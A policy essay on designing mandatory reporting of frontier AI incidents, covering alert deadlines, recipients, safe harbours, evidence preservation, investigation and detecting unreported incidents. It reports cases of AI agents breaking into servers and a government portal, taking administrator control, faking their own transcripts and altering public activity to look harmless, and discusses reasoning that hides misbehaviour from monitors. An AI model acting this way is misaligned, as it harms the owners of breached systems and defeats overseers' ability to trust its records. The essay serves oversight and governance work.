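> On 5 July we found that AI agents had taken administrator-level control of one of our software servers. We have taken the server offline and kept the logs. The agents use models we have not released. We do not know whether they reached anyone else's systems. We have not decided when to restart testing. Our duty officer will answer at any hour on the number you have.

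An engineer could write this alert in ten minutes. Under a 24-hour rule, it would have been due on 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed cybersecurity testing, so an official could have asked before testing resumed how the company knew that the agents were contained. Under a 72-hour rule, it would not have been due until 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

A first notice should leave out working details of an unrepaired weakness, which would help the next attacker if the message leaked. The agents in July, for example, used several weaknesses that nobody had known about. The developer should give details of such weaknesses directly to the software's supplier, and to the agency over a secure channel. The notice should also leave out passwords, personal data, complete transcripts and details of a model's design, because a duty officer may forward it to a dozen people. It should include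 times and internet addresses, because a victim under attack can use them immediately.

The first notice should also leave out guesses about the cause and any legal argument about whether the event qualifies for reporting. A lawyer's review of that argument can easily take longer than writing the notice.

### Who should receive the alert

OpenAI's Medicare email was a reasonable first notice in most respects, since it explained what the model did, what it reached and what OpenAI had found no evidence of. But it went to a public mailbox that also received hoaxes, as the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted. Services Australia's security operations centre worked around the clock, but its analysts joined the investigation more than four days after the email arrived.

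A 24-hour deadline for the developer is of little use if the agency takes 36 hours to read the alert. The law should also require the agency to staff a line at all times, acknowledge each alert within an hour, and register each developer's contacts in advance so that staff can tell a real alert from a hoax.

A recipient needs a mix of qualities that Kolt and colleagues call a new "muscle" for governments to develop. The table gives the typical strengths of five possible recipients, though individual agencies vary.

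| Recipient | Expertise | Staffed at all hours | Secure channels | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency, such as CISA | Intrusions and likely targets; less on model behaviour | Usually | Good | Can warn and help victims; seldom able to halt a test |
| Intelligence or defence body, such as the NSA | Foreign hackers and stolen secrets | Usually | Best | Can pursue a thief abroad; limited authority over companies at home |
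| Technical AI institute, such as NIST's centre | Model behaviour and testing | Rarely | Varies | Mostly advice |
| Commerce ministry | Technology exports and industry | Rarely | Varies | Can restrict exports |
| State office | Depends on the parent agency | Emergency offices usually; financial regulators rarely | Limited for national security material | Can refer a case for state penalties |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a reporting hub that NIST would probably run, modelled partly on systems in aviation and medicine. NIST would be well suited to studying reports but not to taking urgent calls overnight. An institute that tests models can also be a party to the incident, as happened when an Anthropic model tried to add malicious code to a public project during a UK government test.

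Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security, and that a report achieves little if it stays in an agency with limited authority. California's reports at least go to an emergency office, which is used to handling urgent calls.

The best recipient for alerts is probably the cyber agency's operations centre, with specialists from the AI institute on call to interpret them. The centre would immediately pass reports of suspected theft of model weights to law enforcement and intelligence officials. Kolt and colleagues similarly expect the right recipient to depend on the information, with biosecurity agencies receiving biosecurity reports.

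This arrangement still leaves nobody with clear authority over the developer. An agency that learns of escaped agents may want the company to stop a training run, but over the telephone it can only ask. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have the agency use reports to get developers to improve their security procedures, but those improvements would come after the emergency. The law should specify which official can order a temporary halt, and the operations centre should have that person's number.

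### One entry point, foreign governments and victims

One theft could require reports to a cyber agency, a commerce ministry, several states and the European AI Office, each with its own form. A single entry point would let the developer file once. It would timestamp the report and send it to every authority the developer selects, and each law would count the report as filed at that time.

CSET's earlier paper describes a "federated" framework that could support a single entry point for reports, in which one central authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies adapt them. The first notice could be the same everywhere, with extra pages for personal data or investor disclosures. Legislators would also have to specify that filing under one law is not an admission that the event qualifies under another. A failure or breach of the single entry point would affect everyone at once, so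 developers would need a telephone number as a backup, and the most sensitive evidence should be kept elsewhere.

A report to a developer's home government does not automatically reach the government of a foreign victim. If the United States had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of discovery, the US government would have heard by mid-August, but the Australian government would have heard only if US officials had passed the report on. The developer should have to notify the national cyber centre of any country where it knows of a victim at the same time as its home agency.

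Governments need to agree in advance on how to share sensitive details that the developer can't safely send abroad itself. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements. They expect the European AI Office to receive reports that would be useful to public safety in the United States, and the reverse will also be true.

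The developer should alert victims directly, no later than it alerts the government, unless police ask for a short delay to catch an intruder. Victims often have no other warning. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why its own systems missed the breach. The alert should list the systems the agent touched, the times, the internet addresses it used, any passwords it obtained and any files it left behind. The developer should also ask the victim to preserve its logs.

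A message from a stranger saying that an AI has broken into a company's server sounds like fraud. The agency could solve this by giving the developer a reference number when it receives the developer's alert. The developer would include the number in its message to the victim, who could call its national cyber centre to check that the warning was real.

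## Specifying confidentiality, investigation and enforcement

A candid alert can be used as evidence against the company that sends it. An account of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it helps prevent the next incident, but Hoefer points out that it could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A drafter can respond with a heavy penalty for not reporting, which may produce more reports but may also lead companies to look less hard for incidents.

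### When silence pays

Suppose a developer finds that its agent has broken into another company's server, and nobody else knows. All the sums in this example are invented. Reporting costs the developer $20 million: $1 million in staff time, $4 million in compensation to the victim and $15 million in fines for the incident itself. If it stays silent and the incident never comes out, it pays nothing. If the incident does come out, it pays the compensation, the fines and a further penalty for its silence. Silence is therefore cheaper whenever

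chance of discovery × ($19 million + penalty for silence) < $20 million.

The table shows how likely discovery must be before reporting costs a company less than not reporting. In the last column, the government waives the $15 million in fines for a company that reports promptly, which cuts the cost of reporting to $5 million.

| Penalty for silence | Silence pays if the chance of discovery is below | The same, if prompt reporters pay no fines |
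|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 25% |
| $10 million | 69% | 17% |
| $30 million | 41% | 10% |
| $100 million | 17% | 4% |

The three state laws allow a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. With that penalty, a company is better off staying silent unless discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $181 million to make reporting worthwhile, or $31 million with the waiver.

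The penalty also affects whether a company searches its old logs. Suppose they contain an incident that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding. A company that never searches can't be punished for hiding an incident it didn't know about, so its expected cost is 10% of $19 million, or $1.9 million. With a $1 million penalty, a company that searches and stays silent expects to pay $2 million, only slightly more. With a $200 million penalty, a company that searches will report the incident at a cost of $20 million, which is $18.1 million more than if it had never searched. The waiver reduces this difference to $3.1 million, and a separate penalty for failing to monitor could remove the rest.

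Few companies will make this calculation explicitly, and many have other reasons to report, including concern for the victim. The chance of discovery also varies widely. It was high for the intrusion into Hugging Face, which monitored its own servers, and low for the takeover of OpenAI's internal server, which outsiders could not see.

### Confidentiality and safe harbours

Keeping reports out of public records, as all three states do, is easy for the government and reassures companies that competitors won't read them. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the system works. European aviation law deals with this by removing identifying details from reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the law as proof that reporting can be mandatory without punishing the person who reports, and suggests replacing narrative accounts with categories broad enough that each covers several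 reports.

That would work badly for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Anyone who read in August that agents had used a package repository as a message board would have known whose agents they were, and a category vague enough to hide the company would leave out what others could learn from the incident. It makes more sense to keep the report confidential only until the developer has repaired the weakness, and then have the agency publish a summary naming the company.

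Companies may worry more about their incident reports being used in court than about who reads them. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can obtain the other's documents. Physicians' stated intentions are weak evidence of what AI companies would do. But Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms afraid of litigation deliberately keep fewer records, which would hurt both investigators and plaintiffs. Protecting the report makes it harder for victims to prove their case, so the protection should cover only the report and not the logs it is based on.

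A safe harbour can also waive fines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives them for inadvertent violations that people report to NASA's confidential system within 10 days, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. For AI, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for firms that disclose near misses. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours before relying on them.

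One objection to a safe harbour is that it shields negligence. A developer could run careless tests, report each break-in on time and never pay a fine. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to be liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop that makes their other obligations matter.

A blanket safe harbour would indeed be a mistake, but a conditional one gives up less than it seems to. In the example, a silent company with a 10% chance of discovery faces an expected fine of only $1.5 million, so that is all the deterrence the government loses by waiving the $15 million. At a 90% chance of discovery it would lose $13.5 million, which is a good reason to withhold the waiver once somebody else has found the incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a model in which companies receive reduced penalties or immunity if they find violations through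 systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. A clause on these lines might read:

> The agency may not fine a developer for an incident that the developer reported on time, in good faith and before learning that anyone else had discovered it. Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer in court. These protections do not cover reckless or deliberate conduct, false reports, or a failure that the developer had already committed to repairing. They do not limit a victim's right to compensation or anyone's use of the underlying logs.

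OpenAI's July report on Hugging Face would not have qualified, because the victim had already published. A report on the Medicare breach could have qualified in mid-August, but not if OpenAI waited until September.

Protecting employees who report incidents makes discovery more likely without requiring inspectors. Two people familiar with the German wiki episode talked to Reuters, so insiders are evidently willing to talk, and a legal route to the agency would get their information to somebody who could act on it. The law should protect contractors and outside testers as well as staff, and override confidentiality agreements. Even so, Wei and Heim report that fear of reprisal persists in anonymous systems. If only six people ran the test in question, a promise of anonymity may offer little protection.

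Penalties are still necessary for companies that conceal what they know. Kolt and colleagues propose sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would push companies to set up proper internal procedures. Sanctions can work only if the rule is clear. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that responded to a US regulator's vague requirements by denying that defects existed or affected safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for the same faults. For AI, a penalty set as a share of revenue and increased each day a company fails to report would work better than a fixed sum, because it would still matter to the largest companies and would give a company that is already late a reason to report.

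### What other industries show

American aviation has two kinds of reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Near misses go to NASA's confidential system, which has existed since 1975. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a private pilot recalls missing part of a controller's instruction because of another radio call, flying through the corner of restricted airspace as a result, and filing a report with NASA. No one was harmed, but a controller who hears of ten such cases can change the wording of the instruction.

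The choice of NASA matters because NASA doesn't regulate pilots or airlines. NASA removes names before storing the reports, which the FAA generally can't use for enforcement. The NTSB has no regulatory power either, and lets outside experts and interested parties join its investigations, which Wei and Heim credit with making the process more collaborative.

Nuclear power relies more on mandatory reporting, which in the United States covers some failures that harm nobody. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, and generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it joins. The national systems select which reports to pass on, so that other countries receive the cases with general lessons.

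In medicine, about 90% of the reports in the US regulator's central database come from manufacturers, who must file them, according to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite. The best evidence that a duty to report changes behaviour comes from cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a study of states that made companies tell the attorney general about breaches, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies took more care. Cyber reporting also shows the risk of duplication, since 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate others.

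Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People tell more to a body that can't punish them. The same should be true in AI, so NIST's centre could collect and study near misses while a different agency imposes fines. Wei and Heim exclude attacks on AI systems by outsiders, so their study is a better guide to reporting runaway agents than to reporting stolen weights.

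Voluntary participation is poorly suited to frontier AI. The few of 800 railways that joined a confidential system could at least learn from one another, but if one of five AI companies refuses, the system loses a fifth of the industry and perhaps the most capable model. Aviation also runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies.

Proposals to copy aviation's incident reporting tend to overlook who it protects. NASA's system mainly protects individuals, such as a pilot who might lose a licence, and the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The nearest equivalent in AI is a confidential channel for engineers, which would be a much smaller concession than immunity for their employers. SAFE, a reporting scheme that an industry alliance proposed after the Hugging Face breach, offers neither. Reports would go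 to the alliance, and TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* notes that the proposal has no legal safe harbour and no independent body to hold the data.

Because AI is changing fast, governments have reason to start with a small reporting system. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that they can develop such systems step by step, without a large new agency. Having few frontier developers makes this easier, since one official can call all of them in a morning to ask whether a form makes sense. Wei and Heim warn that such close contact can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

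### Preserving the evidence

The first duty after an alert is to keep the evidence. National Law Review reports that the federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers to preserve model weights, checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), test environments and time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs. The exact version matters because an AI system may behave differently when an incident is rerun. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this as an obstacle to reproducing incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

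An agent can also alter the records of its own conduct. The July agents extensively researched how to fake their transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents had faked the recorded results of actions in at least 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful fake would be designed to be hard to find. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that in a separate incident, during UK government testing, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless.

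Developers should therefore copy logs at once to storage that agents can't reach, and this duty should begin at the same time as the duty to alert. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but couldn't rule it out. The victim's logs provide a check because, as an opinion piece in TechRadar argues, they are written by the receiving system rather than the agent.

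Preservation can conflict with privacy rules and routine data-deletion schedules, so the law should specify which prevails and for how long. Preserving a dangerous model also leaves it in storage, where somebody might steal it.

### Independent investigation

METR's work on the Hugging Face case is the best available example of what outsiders can and can't learn. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

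| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | A copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Some messages sent by other routes |
| Agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | Exact times for most actions, and small parts of many transcripts |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents | The unreleased model that powered about 95% |
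| OpenAI's systems | Extra data on request | Direct access |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Any power to require answers |
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs |
| Publication | Their own conclusions | The final say on removing non-public information |

OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model, and said even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was sensible containment, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same again.

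METR had planned two days, but it made repeat visits and revised its report substantially each time. It first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. An investigator therefore needs the right to return with more questions and some say in how the company selects the data.

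There was so much data that METR had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. A public investigator would need its own computing budget and a choice of models from other developers.

METR praised OpenAI's openness and said in its redaction statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions without disclosure in the report. But METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its findings. Any investigation that depends on an invitation raises the same worry, and a legal power to investigate would remove it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent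 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for such a power, with access like the NTSB's once an incident passes a set severity.

CSET has proposed a safety board to find the root causes of significant incidents, and GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Ortega lists the access an agency would need: extensive use of the model, some ability to examine its inner workings, and the relevant documents and test results. A drafter should add interviews with staff and the power to set the investigation's scope. The developer could ask to remove trade secrets from the published version, but the agency would decide. If a government institute was running the test, someone else should investigate.

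### Repairs, shared lessons and publication

GovAI recommends making developers plan repairs and having someone check that they carry them out. The federal guidance describes a practical test of replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. This test is a minimum, because a developer can pass it and still miss an agent that takes a slightly different route.

A corrective plan should explain how the company will know that the model's misbehaviour has stopped, because some fixes can hide it without ending it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites experiments in which penalising a model for what it wrote in its visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer that trains a model to stop mentioning break-ins may find that the model still breaks into systems but no longer mentions it in its reasoning.

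Ortega would let the agency require all relevant developers to adopt an improvement, not only the one that had the incident. Such orders would spread a bad fix as quickly as a good one. It would be safer for the agency to start with advice and reserve orders for weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting at several companies.

Developers may hesitate to warn one another directly. *AI Security Priorities* names antitrust law, liability and contracts as barriers, and suggests a dedicated information-sharing centre for AI. If the agency passes on the attack method, competitors have less need to talk to one another. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely, even when they report an incident.

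A public account should follow once disclosure is safe. SAFE's proposed timetable, with preliminary findings after 30 days and an update on repairs after 90, is a reasonable model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published faster than that after one of its own tests went wrong. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published a report on 4 August. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid single out the total number of runs as missing from most disclosures. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, which would be a far higher rate if the company ran a thousand tests than if it ran ten million.

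### Finding incidents that nobody reported

Developers will not find every incident, even if they search harder. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training and testing runs behind two of its reported cases, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents but missed a fourth.

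Outsiders have found traces of such agents on the public internet. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce moved the earliest known activity back from May 2026 to March, and possibly to November 2025. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers has found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these findings are small, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company ran the agents. A government team could do the same work and send its findings to developers to check, as it would a victim's report.

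The federal guidance advises developers to plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent. An agency could also place its own decoy servers and passwords online. If agents from one developer touched 20 decoys and the developer reported five of the contacts, the agency could roughly estimate how much goes unreported.

Inspectors could read a random sample of a developer's transcripts, but this works only for large incidents. If they read 1% of the transcripts and an incident involved 700 agents, as the attack on Hugging Face did, they have a 99.9% chance of reading at least one of those agents' transcripts. If one agent sent one false tip to the police, the chance is 1%. Finding small incidents requires a targeted search, for example of every connection from a test environment to an outside address.

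Incidents that predate a reporting law need separate treatment. OpenAI has said its review of past agent activity will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties. A new law could give every developer six months to report earlier incidents without fines, while preserving victims' claims. Without this amnesty, a developer that had not yet searched its old logs would have a financial reason not to search them.
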